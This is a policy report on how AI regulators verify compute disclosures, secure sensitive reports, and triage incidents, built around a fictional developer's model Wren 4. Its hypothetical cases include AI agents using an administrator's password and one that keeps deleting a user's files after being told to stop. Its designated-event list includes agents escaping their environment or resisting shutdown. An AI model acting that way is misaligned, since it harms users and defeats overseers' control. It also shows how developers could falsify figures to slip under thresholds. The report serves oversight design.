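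The figure also matters to companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Wren 4, that would be about 3.7×10^25 FLOP. A company that can't be expected to know or estimate Wren 4's figure must instead use a third of the EU threshold, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Tessel's secrecy could therefore bring a customer under the law with about a tenth as much compute.

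### The fields an agency needs

The EU's notification has room for the inputs to an estimate but doesn't require them as separate fields. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, with details of the hardware and architecture. Tessel's final record could look like this:

| Field | Tessel's entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Wren 4, build 117 | Links the figure to incidents and test results |
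| Status | Final; replaces the estimate made before training | Separates plans from measurements |
| Counting rule | EU guidelines; no teacher model or private synthetic data | Explains differences between totals |
| Total | 1.1×10^26 FLOP, within 10% | Shows whether the range crosses a threshold |
| Pretraining | 7.2×10^25 by architecture; 7.3×10^25 by hardware | Lets an analyst compare the methods |
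| Later training | 4×10^25, with both estimates attached | Stops the developer from reporting only the first run |
| Architecture inputs | 4×10^11 active parameters; 3×10^13 tokens | Lets the agency repeat the first sum |
| Hardware inputs | 30,000 chips; 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format; 40% utilisation; 70 days | Lets the agency repeat the second sum |
| Location and owner | One data centre, rented from a cloud company | Shows who else holds records |

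Averages are enough for the hardware inputs. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every 30 minutes, and full logs for every chip would overwhelm the analyst. The architecture inputs are often more commercially sensitive, so the agency should protect them at least as carefully as the total compute figure.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to report the figure, but Cal OES could ask them for a copy of their EU notification. Any company that sells a model above 10^26 FLOP in Europe should have filed one, and sending a copy would take almost no effort. New York's office might use its rulemaking power to require the record above.

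### Checks, and what they miss

The easiest check is to compare the two estimates. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible, and as evidence that a developer hasn't complied. That standard is reasonable for accusing a developer but much too loose for deciding when to ask questions. If Tessel reported 9×10^25 instead of 1.1×10^26, a reduction of less than a fifth would put it below the American threshold. An analyst should ask about any gap that could put the model on the other side of a threshold, while remembering that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

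Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that the figures are true, because the developer supplies all of them. If Tessel halved both the number of tokens and the number of days it reported, the architecture and hardware methods would both give 3.6×10^25 FLOP. With the later training included, the false total would be 7.6×10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26, and the record would still look consistent.

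Records of chips and data centres come partly from outside the developer. An agency could use company announcements, purchase records and planning documents to keep a list of large clusters and their owners. If Tessel claimed to have used 10,000 chips but its data centre held 30,000, an analyst would have reason to ask about the difference. But the list would show only the cluster's capacity. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could perform about 3.8×10^26 operations in a year, and Tessel might have used them to train several small models or to serve customers. The list would also miss chips that Tessel rented elsewhere.

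Electricity records can narrow this down. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 70 days of training uses about 71 gigawatt-hours and 35 days uses half as much. A meter reading could therefore reveal a false number of days, but a meter for the whole building is weaker evidence because it can't separate training from other work. The AI Act already requires providers to document known or estimated energy use. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* must keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after release, so the AI Office can ask for them long after the training run.

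Cloud companies hold the best independent records for rented hardware. They know how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how fast the connections between the chips were. Tens of thousands of closely connected chips in use for weeks suggest a large training run. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined developer could split the work among several cloud companies. The records are also less independent if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as they do at Google.

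Regulators may find the records harder to get than to read. Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act gives the EU clear authority to demand them, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which the developer asks its cloud company to confirm the figures. Such a scheme would also suit Cal OES. A refusal wouldn't prove anything, but analysts could use it to decide which figures to examine more closely.

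Comparisons with a developer's declaration cannot reveal a run that the developer never declared. Cloud companies could help find such runs by identifying their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Employees could report them, and an analyst could look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Unusually good performance is weak evidence, however, because better algorithms or a strong teacher model could also explain it.

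Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a more intrusive option. Auditors would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use without seeing what it was computing. They would still need a good list of data centres to know where the chips are.

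### The American reporting system that never settled

The US government once planned to collect model figures and data-centre records together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a data centre's maximum speed (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The order also directed the government to require US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

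In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make reporting on models and computing clusters routine. Every quarter, companies would have told the department about training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. They would then have answered questions about matters such as security and safety tests. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

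California and New York kept the 10^26 figure for models but didn't add a duty to report data centres, so their agencies lack a second set of records that would help them check a developer's claims.

The federal data-centre threshold was also too high for that purpose. Tessel's 30,000 chips have a combined maximum speed of 3×10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the reporting level. Yet at 40% utilisation they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 96 days, within the two to four months that large training runs usually last. To catch any run of that size lasting up to four months, a regulator would have to set the threshold at about 2.4×10^19 operations per second, or 24,000 of Tessel's chips.

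### Compute as a first filter

Critics object that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Caputo argued in January 2025 that companies were finding other ways to improve performance, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The compute used when customers run a model this way isn't part of training, so the model can become much more useful while its official figure stays the same.

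Training that uses little compute can also have large effects. Erben and colleagues examine a technique that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. For one version of Llama, it took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The model's average benchmark score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can significantly improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for safety. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any one of them, and a regulator may care most about a single task, such as designing a pathogen.

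Defenders reply that regulators need compute only to choose which models to examine more closely. Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers often discover capabilities only after training or even after release. Compute is known earlier, and a threshold spares small companies from tests they don't need. On this view, an agency should never treat a compute figure as proof that a model is dangerous or safe.

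Regulators need to adjust the compute threshold regularly, and there are reasons both to lower and to raise it. More efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP to keep the number of covered models manageable.

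LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

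Compute is easier to defend as a first filter in the EU than in California. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models, including after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also exempt a model that passed the threshold but turns out to be less capable. Cal OES has neither power, so a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP stays outside SB 53's mandatory incident reporting, however capable it is, unless the Legislature changes the definition.

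## Moving and storing sensitive disclosures securely

A frontier developer's disclosures are worth stealing. A competitor could learn from Tessel's compute record how large Wren 4 is and how long its training took. A criminal could use an incident report that describes a flaw Tessel hasn't fixed, such as a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. Transcripts of weapons tests may contain the instructions the safeguards are meant to block, and an employee named in a complaint could lose their career if it leaked.

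The agency is a more attractive target than any single developer, because it holds sensitive disclosures from all of them. A leak would make developers reluctant to send more than the legal minimum.

### Matching the channel to the damage

Maximum protection would be wrong for most disclosures, since an analyst who has to enter a locked room to read a routine report will read it late. An agency can instead sort disclosures by the damage a leak would do and give each tier its own channel:

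| Tier | Typical contents | Damage from a leak | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Reports from users and victims | Embarrassment; exposure of the person who reported | Public portal |
| Confidential | Developers' incident reports, internal-use summaries, compute records | Rivals learn trade secrets; investors trade on the news | Authenticated portal or machine interface |
| Dangerous | Transcripts of weapons or hacking tests, unfixed ways around safeguards | Attackers copy the method | Inspection on the developer's premises |
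| National security | A working attack on software or cryptography that millions of people rely on | Serious harm before anyone can fix the problem | Classified network |

A disclosure often spans several tiers, so the form should let Tessel split it. If the agency treated the whole report as strictly as its most sensitive page, the triage staff would see none of it. In the ventilation incident, Tessel can send the dates, places and injuries through the authenticated portal immediately. The logs showing how the agents used an administrator's password might help someone repeat the attack, so they can stay at Tessel until an official comes to read them.

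The developer should propose the tier, because it knows what its files contain, but the agency must be able to change that tier. Otherwise a developer could put merely embarrassing facts in the top tier, where few officials would read them.

### Three breaches at regulators

In 2016 a hacker broke into EDGAR, the system that listed companies use to file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC (2019) alleges that he got past the login controls and took test files, which companies can send in advance to check that EDGAR will accept the real ones. Some companies had put their real, unpublished earnings in these files. Traders used the stolen figures before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

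The Hedge Fund Journal reported that one test file also contained two people's social security numbers. SEC staff did not tell their new chairman, Jay Clayton, about the intrusion until August 2017, according to his *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* (2019). Markets Media reported that he then ordered a review of which types of data EDGAR should take in.

The SEC decided to collect some data later and to stop collecting other data. In 2018 it stopped asking for social security numbers and birth dates on certain forms. The SEC's *Amendments to the Timing Requirements for Filing Reports on Form N-PORT* (2019) let investment funds file monthly lists of their holdings up to 60 days after the end of the quarter, instead of 30 days after each month. After the longer wait, the lists were less useful to a thief. Funds still had to compile each list within 30 days and produce it promptly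 if the SEC asked. The SEC also made its software reject any filing that a fund had labelled private but sent by the public route. The delay meant that the SEC received older data, and in 2024 it voted to speed up the filings again.

The SEC took much longer to fix EDGAR's login. Several people at a company could share one set of access codes, and EDGAR had no multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. The SEC's *Final Rule and Form Amendments* (2024) ended code sharing and required multifactor authentication, but filers did not have to comply until 15 September 2025, about nine years after the theft (SEC's *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now* (2025)).

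The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) couldn't tell what an intruder had seen in its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held lists of chemicals, plant layouts, assessments of plants' security weaknesses, and data on people the government had checked for terrorist links. CISA (2024) told the companies that someone had planted a hidden program on the tool's remote-access device in January 2024 and used it several times over two days. Four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product.

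CISA found no evidence that the intruder took data. But it could see so little inside the "antiquated" tool that it could not rule out theft with high confidence, according to a notice to Congress attached to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley (2025). CISA had encrypted the personal data but stored copies of the keys in the same environment, although it believed the intruder couldn't see them.

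The tool held data on 506,191 vetted people. Some company submissions dated back to 2007, and CISA still had the records online six months after its legal authority for the programme lapsed in July 2023. CISA had no contact details for the people it had vetted, so it asked companies to warn them. It took the tool off the network but didn't write to the companies until almost five months after the intrusion.

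The breach with the clearest effect on reporting was at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2025 the OCC (2025) told Congress that intruders had read staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. They got in through a service account, a type normally used by software, that had administrator privileges. Microsoft noticed the activity in February. By then, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Banking Dive, the intruders had been active since May 2023 and had reached more than 100 mailboxes and roughly 150,000 emails. PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks* reports that the emails may have included banks' assessments of their own vulnerabilities.

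The OCC published a notice in February, but many banks learned of the breach only from press reports in April, according to S&P Global. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. Banking Dive reports that Bank of America also paused but Citi didn't, because it hadn't routinely emailed classified information. Citi had in effect already sorted its disclosures into tiers, so it could keep reporting.

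In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said it had reset every credential in its Microsoft system, tightened its oversight of the contractor running its email, and asked outside firms to examine its portal, BankNet. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) also lists round-the-clock monitoring and alerts when email settings deviate from a secure standard.

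A portal can fail too. In February 2026 a good-faith researcher found a flaw in BankNet, and the OCC (2026) fixed it the next day and suspended access. Staff reviewed months of activity logs over the weekend, and the OCC (2026) could then state that nobody else had gained access and no data had left the system. CISA had been unable to give such a clear answer about its own tool because it had poor visibility into it.

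SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, complains that financial regulators haven't carried out data-protection recommendations that a joint working group made in 2022. Its members have an interest in sending regulators less information, but the complaint is hard to dismiss because the OCC's own acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" for the email breach.

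### Controls for each channel

Anyone can use the public portal, so the agency should mark every report as unverified. It should also accept anonymous reports. If a sender claims to speak for a developer, staff should call a contact the company has already registered. The log should record the time, the case number and the names of officials who opened the report. It shouldn't keep senders' IP addresses, because a leak could then expose an employee. Staff can delete obvious spam within weeks. Developers and the public can safely share a single link, as they do at Cal OES, if it leads each group to a separate system.

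The current rules for EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, are a good starting point for controlling access to a disclosure portal. Each person has an individual account with multifactor authentication, and each company normally names at least two administrators, who confirm the list of authorized users every year. The portal should move each upload to storage that can't be reached from the internet and then delete its own copy, so that an intruder on the portal would find only files from the last few minutes. The encryption keys should be kept on a different system.

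Analysts should get access case by case. SB 53 requires Cal OES to limit reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and the office should treat all incident reports the same way. Staff should send each other links instead of attachments, because an emailed attachment leaves a copy in the sender's mailbox and in every recipient's. The system should log every search, opening and download on a separate machine where an administrator can't edit the record.

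Developers will want to try the portal before a real deadline. Given what happened with EDGAR's test files, the agency should give them invented data to submit and delete test uploads the same day.

A **machine interface** lets a developer's software send files without a person logging in. A few developers filing a few incident reports don't need one, but it would help with evaluation logs too large to upload by hand. The software's key is similar to the service account that the OCC's intruders exploited, so it should only allow sending. Someone who stole the key could still file false reports, but couldn't read what developers had submitted.

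The safest way for an agency to handle a dangerous file is to read it at the developer's office without making a copy. An official shows identification, reads the file on the company's machine and leaves with notes that omit the method it describes. Both sides sign a list of what the official read, and the agency keeps only the notes and the list. Embedded assessors already read sensitive material inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do so by agreement with the companies.

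A developer with the only copy of a file can change or lose it, and OpenAI's dispute with the Attorney General over subpoenas is a good reason not to rely on goodwill. The official can record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits even one character, and check the file against it on the next visit. A hash can't prevent deletion, so the law also needs to require the developer to preserve the file. Cal OES can't demand such visits under SB 53, but the AI Office can inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises.

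On a classified network, the government checks every user's background, issues the accounts and equipment, and monitors how people use them. Readers need both a clearance and a reason to see the particular file, and classification rules determine how long it is kept. A small developer may have nobody with a clearance, so it needs a federal office where it can hand over the material in person. A state agency with few cleared staff should normally receive only a case number and the name of the federal office that holds the details.

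How long to keep a file depends partly on how long it stays dangerous. A flaw loses most of its value to attackers after the developer fixes it, and a model's size matters less to rivals after a few newer releases, but instructions for making a pathogen never become safe. The agency should therefore keep the short structured record of each incident for decades, so that analysts can compare cases, but delete attachments, starting with the most dangerous, once it has closed the case and no investigation needs them.

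SB 53 sets no retention period for these disclosures. The EU's AI Act is stricter. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

### What the law keeps private, and from whom

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from protected employees from the California Public Records Act. Without the exemption, Cal OES would need another legal ground to refuse a competitor's request for Tessel's report.

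The exemption covers the reports themselves, so an internal memo that quotes one may need separate protection. It also doesn't bind the federal government. If Cal OES sends a report to a federal agency, that copy falls under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Before passing a report on, Cal OES and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they decide whether to send it. They should label every copy they send with its tier, its permitted readers and a deletion date.

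Companies also want to know whether a report can become evidence against them. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, governments generally can't penalize a company based on information they obtained solely from its report to CISA, and nobody can introduce the report in court. SB 53 has no such limit on reuse.

California would be unwise to copy that rule in full. The Attorney General is the only enforcer of SB 53 and may have no other way to learn of an event, so a company could protect itself from almost any penalty by reporting first. Under a narrower rule, a prompt and honest report couldn't be the only evidence for a penalty. The Attorney General could still use it to find logs and witnesses, and punish a late or false report.

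Employees who report their own company also need their identities protected. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against safety staff, but keeping their identities secret also makes retaliation harder. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others, puts the reporter's name on a detachable strip. When analysts have no more questions, NASA returns the strip and keeps no copy. It doesn't do this for reports of accidents or crimes.

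An AI agency can't always discard names, because an investigator may need to contact the employee again months later. CISA's experience also shows the harm of holding people's data without a way to warn them. The agency can keep names and contact details in a separate store, link them to reports by a code, and let only two or three officials look them up. Removing the name won't hide the employee's identity if only six people ran the test. An analyst should rewrite the employee's account before anyone outside the office sees it, especially the developer.

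### The case for publication

Secrecy has drawbacks too. The Midas Project could compare what OpenAI did with what it had promised only because the system cards were public. A hospital can't know to stop using a faulty agent if it never hears about the fault, and an agency that leaves reports unread can use the trade secrets exemption to hide that failure.

Cal OES's annual reports will partly meet this need. Counts by type of event could show whether incidents are becoming more common and whether the office reviews what it receives. But the hospital couldn't learn from them which agent to switch off, and another developer couldn't learn why Wren 4 ignored an instruction. The law also bars Cal OES from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, which may leave little to report in a year with few incidents.

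The office could add figures about its own work without identifying anyone: how many reports it received, how long it took to decide on them, and whether it suffered a breach. These would let the Legislature judge the office even in a year with only two incidents.

Delayed publication could provide the missing detail. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. An agency could publish a short account of each closed incident on a similar schedule, after asking the developer to point out anything still dangerous to disclose. It would permanently withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. Cal OES would probably need the developer's consent or a change in the law to publish these accounts, because SB 53 provides only for anonymized, aggregated reports.

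### Urgent messages outside office hours

All three American laws give developers 24 hours to disclose an incident that poses an imminent danger. If Tessel uploads its disclosure at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checks the portal until 9 a.m. on Monday, Tessel has met the deadline but its warning has gone unread for 63 hours. A regulator's office is normally open for only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so most emergencies will probably start when it is closed.

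In 1959, the US government built CRITIC (Critical Information Communications), a system that sends urgent national security warnings to top officials, including the President. In the system's first year, the time warnings took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified CIA report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

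The most detailed public description of CRITIC dates from 1979 and may be out of date. At that time, any government official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could transmit it. An automated system delivered it to all recipients at once and overrode less urgent traffic. The State Department runs regular exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

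Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a version of CRITIC for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A state agency could copy the method with much simpler equipment. It would need a phone number that a duty officer always answers and software that alerts everyone on a list at once. Before sending the alert, the officer would call back a contact the developer had registered, which would stop most hoaxes. Cal OES already staffs a State Warning Center around the clock for other emergencies, so California mainly needs to add a procedure and train the center's staff.

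The first message should contain no secrets. It should identify the developer, the immediate danger, any action needed that night and the channel for sending the details. Without this rule, an engineer in a hurry may email a dangerous file to whoever answers the phone. Night drills would reveal outdated phone numbers and officials who don't know what to do next.

CRITIC connects offices within one government, so an AI agency shouldn't expect the same improvement. The slowest step in reporting to the agency may be a developer's lawyers deciding whether to call, which faster transmission won't speed up.

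### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some disclosures are too sensitive for any ordinary portal, including one made public in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

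The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both are moving their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned.

They haven't said which channel they used to tell the government, or which algorithms are weak. But a web portal encrypts uploads with widely used cryptography. If a disclosure describes a flaw in that cryptography, someone who records the upload and later discovers the flaw could read the file. The portal's log would also be sensitive. If a foreign intelligence service saw even one entry showing that a developer had sent an urgent file on a certain date, it could infer that there was something to look for.

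None of the American reporting laws would have required this disclosure. The models had caused no injury, and nothing suggests they had deceived anyone. The companies disclosed the material voluntarily, and the government's ability to receive it mattered more than any legal deadline.

The government handled its public announcement less well. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026)). Both could be true, since a serious threat may be years away, but few readers could have worked that out. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.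 Bitcoin rose about 3% on the day of the companies' statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. An official who knew the timing in advance could have traded on it, much as the EDGAR thieves traded on stolen earnings information. Agencies that share such a secret should agree on one public text and keep a list of everyone who knows the release date.

A state agency would need only an instruction to move its own portal to post-quantum encryption, starting with the parts that carry files likely to stay sensitive for years, and would have no reason to receive the mathematics.

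A developer will still eventually send something of this kind to the wrong place. The official who opens it should lock the file, tell no one what it contains and phone a named federal contact. Technical staff must then find every copy, including those in backups, and remove them under that contact's direction. The agency should practise this with a harmless file, because a copy would survive in any backup that staff forgot.

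## Sorting incoming reports and finding patterns in them

Once an agency has securely received a disclosure, an officer with a fixed list of steps can decide in minutes who should read it and how soon. Finding patterns across reports takes longer, and the right method depends on how many reports there are. Drug regulators use statistics to search millions of reports, but an agency that gets 20 incident reports a year will learn more by investigating each one.

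### Triage in five steps

Suppose a user tells the public portal that a Wren 4 agent went on deleting her files after she told it to stop. A triage officer would take five steps:

1. Acknowledge the report. Software sends back a case number and the time of receipt. The officer then checks only whether anyone may be in danger now, and if so phones the duty analyst before going further.
2. Check the sender. The officer compares a developer's name with the registered contacts. For a member of the public, it is enough to record whether she saw the event herself and will answer questions.
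3. Merge duplicates. The officer looks for other reports of the same event and links them.
4. Grade severity and credibility, each on its own scale.
5. Assign the case. Either a named analyst takes it, with a date for the next action, or it joins a pool of minor reports that staff study together.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies harmful events by how serious they were, whether they were unexpected and whether the product caused them, as Gailmard and colleagues describe. An AI agency can use the same criteria, but it should also grade severity by the harm an event could have caused. For example, a scale that counted only injuries would give the July attack on Hugging Face the lowest grade.

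Combining severity and credibility into one score would be a mistake. A well-documented nuisance and a poorly documented catastrophe might both score five out of ten, but the nuisance can wait and the possible catastrophe needs a phone call today. A grid keeps them apart:

| Severity | Strong evidence, such as logs or two independent witnesses | Plausible but unconfirmed | Little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
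| Danger now, or a failure that could cause mass harm | Alert officials and the developer at once | Call the developer and any victim the same day | Try to reach the sender the same day |
| Serious harm that has ended | Assign an investigator | Ask for logs within days | Ask the sender for details and keep the case open |
| Minor harm or none | Add to the pool | Add to the pool | Add to the pool, marked as weak |

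A person should review reports of certain events even when the evidence is weak. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends a short list of "designated medical events" that reviewers always examine, whatever the statistics show. Most are conditions usually caused by medicines, and a few are included because they are too serious to miss. An AI regulator's list could include cases where an AI agent left its permitted environment, used a password nobody gave it, resisted a shutdown or gave expert help with a weapon. The regulator should review the list regularly, as the European agency does.

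### Merging duplicates

Reporting systems often receive several reports on the same case. The EU's drug-safety database, EudraVigilance, held 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The difference comes from follow-up reports, so counting reports instead of cases would overstate the number of cases by about 75%.

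Follow-up reports are easy to merge if they share a case number. Researchers who use the FDA's adverse event database typically keep the latest version of each numbered case and drop the rest, as *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) does. An agency can count cases the same way, as long as it keeps the older versions on file.

Independent reports of the same event are hard to match. When a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline said that 54 workers received treatment and another that 24 went to hospital. An officer who matched reports by the number of victims would have recorded two accidents. Matching by date can also fail. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory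 algorithm helped to produce false accusations of fraud. Nobody can say exactly when that incident began or ended.

Duplicates can inflate a count of incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched a news-based monitor run by the OECD for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general.

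Treating reports of two different events as one is worse than counting the same event twice, because it can hide the fact that a failure has happened again. When two reports appear to describe the same event, the officer sorting them should therefore link them and keep both, so that an analyst can separate them later. Linking also strengthens the evidence when a victim and a developer describe the same event independently.

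### Public reports and developers' reports

Developers will file few incident reports, so an analyst should read each one on the day it arrives. A developer's admission that something went wrong is usually credible, because the company has little to gain from inventing it. Its account of the cause and scale deserves more doubt. The developer will have logs, and the analyst should ask for them before the company routinely deletes them.

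Members of the public know what happened to them but rarely know which model version was running. They may send a screenshot, which is easy to fake. The agency can often confirm such a report by asking the developer which version the product was using at that minute and what its logs contain. The request should give the time and the product, but not the sender's name unless the sender agrees.

Publicity also affects public reports far more. EMA's guideline lists reasons reports can surge without a new danger, including unfounded scares, rapid growth in use, duplicates and support schemes that encourage patients to report. After a newspaper covers Wren 4's failure to stop, hundreds of users may remember and report similar episodes. Their reports may be true, but both the article and the model contributed to the increase. Officers should record the date of the first major news story and count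 reports received before and after it separately.

SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to review reports from the public, so a busy office might leave them unread and miss an early warning from a victim like Hugging Face. Software can sort the public queue, but a person should see any report of a designated event.

### How drug regulators find signals

A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new or growing risk and justifies investigation. Drug regulators look for signals in three very large collections:

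- The FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) held reports on drugs from the US and other countries. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system, AEMS, to replace FAERS and other databases. The seven old databases together took in about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. The change didn't alter what companies have to submit, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).
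- EudraVigilance took in almost 1.8 million reports on authorized medicines in 2025, from 1,174 companies as well as national authorities.
- VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs for the World Health Organization, holds over 40 million reports from more than 180 members, according to *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026). It includes reports from the US and EU databases, so a pattern that appears in all three may come from the same patients.

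Drug regulators can't read millions of reports, so software counts every combination of a drug and a reaction, using standard MedDRA terms, and flags those that appear more often than expected. For the EU's medicines, software produced 14,555 summaries of these counts in 2025, at intervals of one, three or six months. Staff at EMA or a national authority review the flagged combinations and look for other evidence. If they think a combination is a valid signal and a designated expert or country confirms it, a committee decides what to do.

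The software uses disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all the others. It can't compare the number of reactions with the number of patients, because the database contains only people who had a problem.

### A worked table

Suppose an AI agency has 4,400 public reports after merging duplicates, of which 400 concern Wren 4. Analysts have coded some of them as "continued after an instruction to stop":

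| | Continued after an instruction to stop | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren 4 | *a* = 12 | *b* = 388 | 400 |
| All other models | *c* = 30 | *d* = 3,970 | 4,000 |

The **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR) divides the event's share of the Wren 4 reports by its share of the other reports:

> PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 3% ÷ 0.75% = 4.0

With only 12 reports, chance could account for part of that. The 95% interval comes from the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

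> Standard error = √(1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)) ≈ 0.34
>
> Interval = 4.0 × e^(±1.96 × 0.34) ≈ 2.1 to 7.8

The **reporting odds ratio** (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. It is almost the same here because the event is rare in both rows:

> ROR = (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *c*) = (12 × 3,970) ÷ (388 × 30) ≈ 4.1

The **information component** (IC) compares the 12 reports with the number the agency would expect if the event had no link to the model. Wren 4 accounts for 400 of 4,400 reports, so it should have about the same fraction of the 42 reports of this event:

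> Expected = 42 × 400 ÷ 4,400 ≈ 3.8
>
> IC = log₂[(12 + 0.5) ÷ (3.8 + 0.5)] ≈ 1.5

An IC of zero means the agency received as many reports as expected, and each additional point means twice as many. Adding 0.5 to both numbers keeps a very rare event from looking dramatic. If the agency expected 0.05 reports and received one, the raw ratio would be 20, but the adjusted ratio is less than 3. *Medications as a Trigger of Sleep-Related Eating Disorder*, which uses VigiBase, gives this protection against false signals as a reason to use the IC. Some analysts leave out the 0.5, as *Metformin-associated diarrhea in FAERS* does, which would give about 1.7 from the same table, so an agency should publish its formula.

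A conventional rule counts a combination as a signal when at least three reports mention it, its PRR is at least 2 and its chi-square statistic is at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and here it is about 17. *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* also counts a combination as a signal if the interval for its ROR lies entirely above 1, or if the lower limit of its IC is above zero. Wren 4 meets all three tests.

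Duplicates could have produced the same result. If six of the 12 reports were copies of the others, the PRR would fall to 2.0, with an interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. That interval includes 1, so the apparent signal could be due to chance.

### What a ratio of four leaves open

The table does not show that Wren 4 is worse at stopping when told to. Tessel's customers may give it longer jobs than they give other models, which would give them more occasions to tell it to stop. Many of the other models may be chatbots that can't act on their own. An analyst should repeat the calculation, comparing Wren 4 only with agents that do similar work. According to EMA's guideline, comparing within subgroups improved the detection of drug reactions in large international databases but may not help in small ones.

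The table also doesn't show how common the failure is, because the 12 reports could come from ten thousand uses of Wren 4 or ten million. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that disproportionality measures can't estimate risk or establish causation, and can only suggest hypotheses to investigate.

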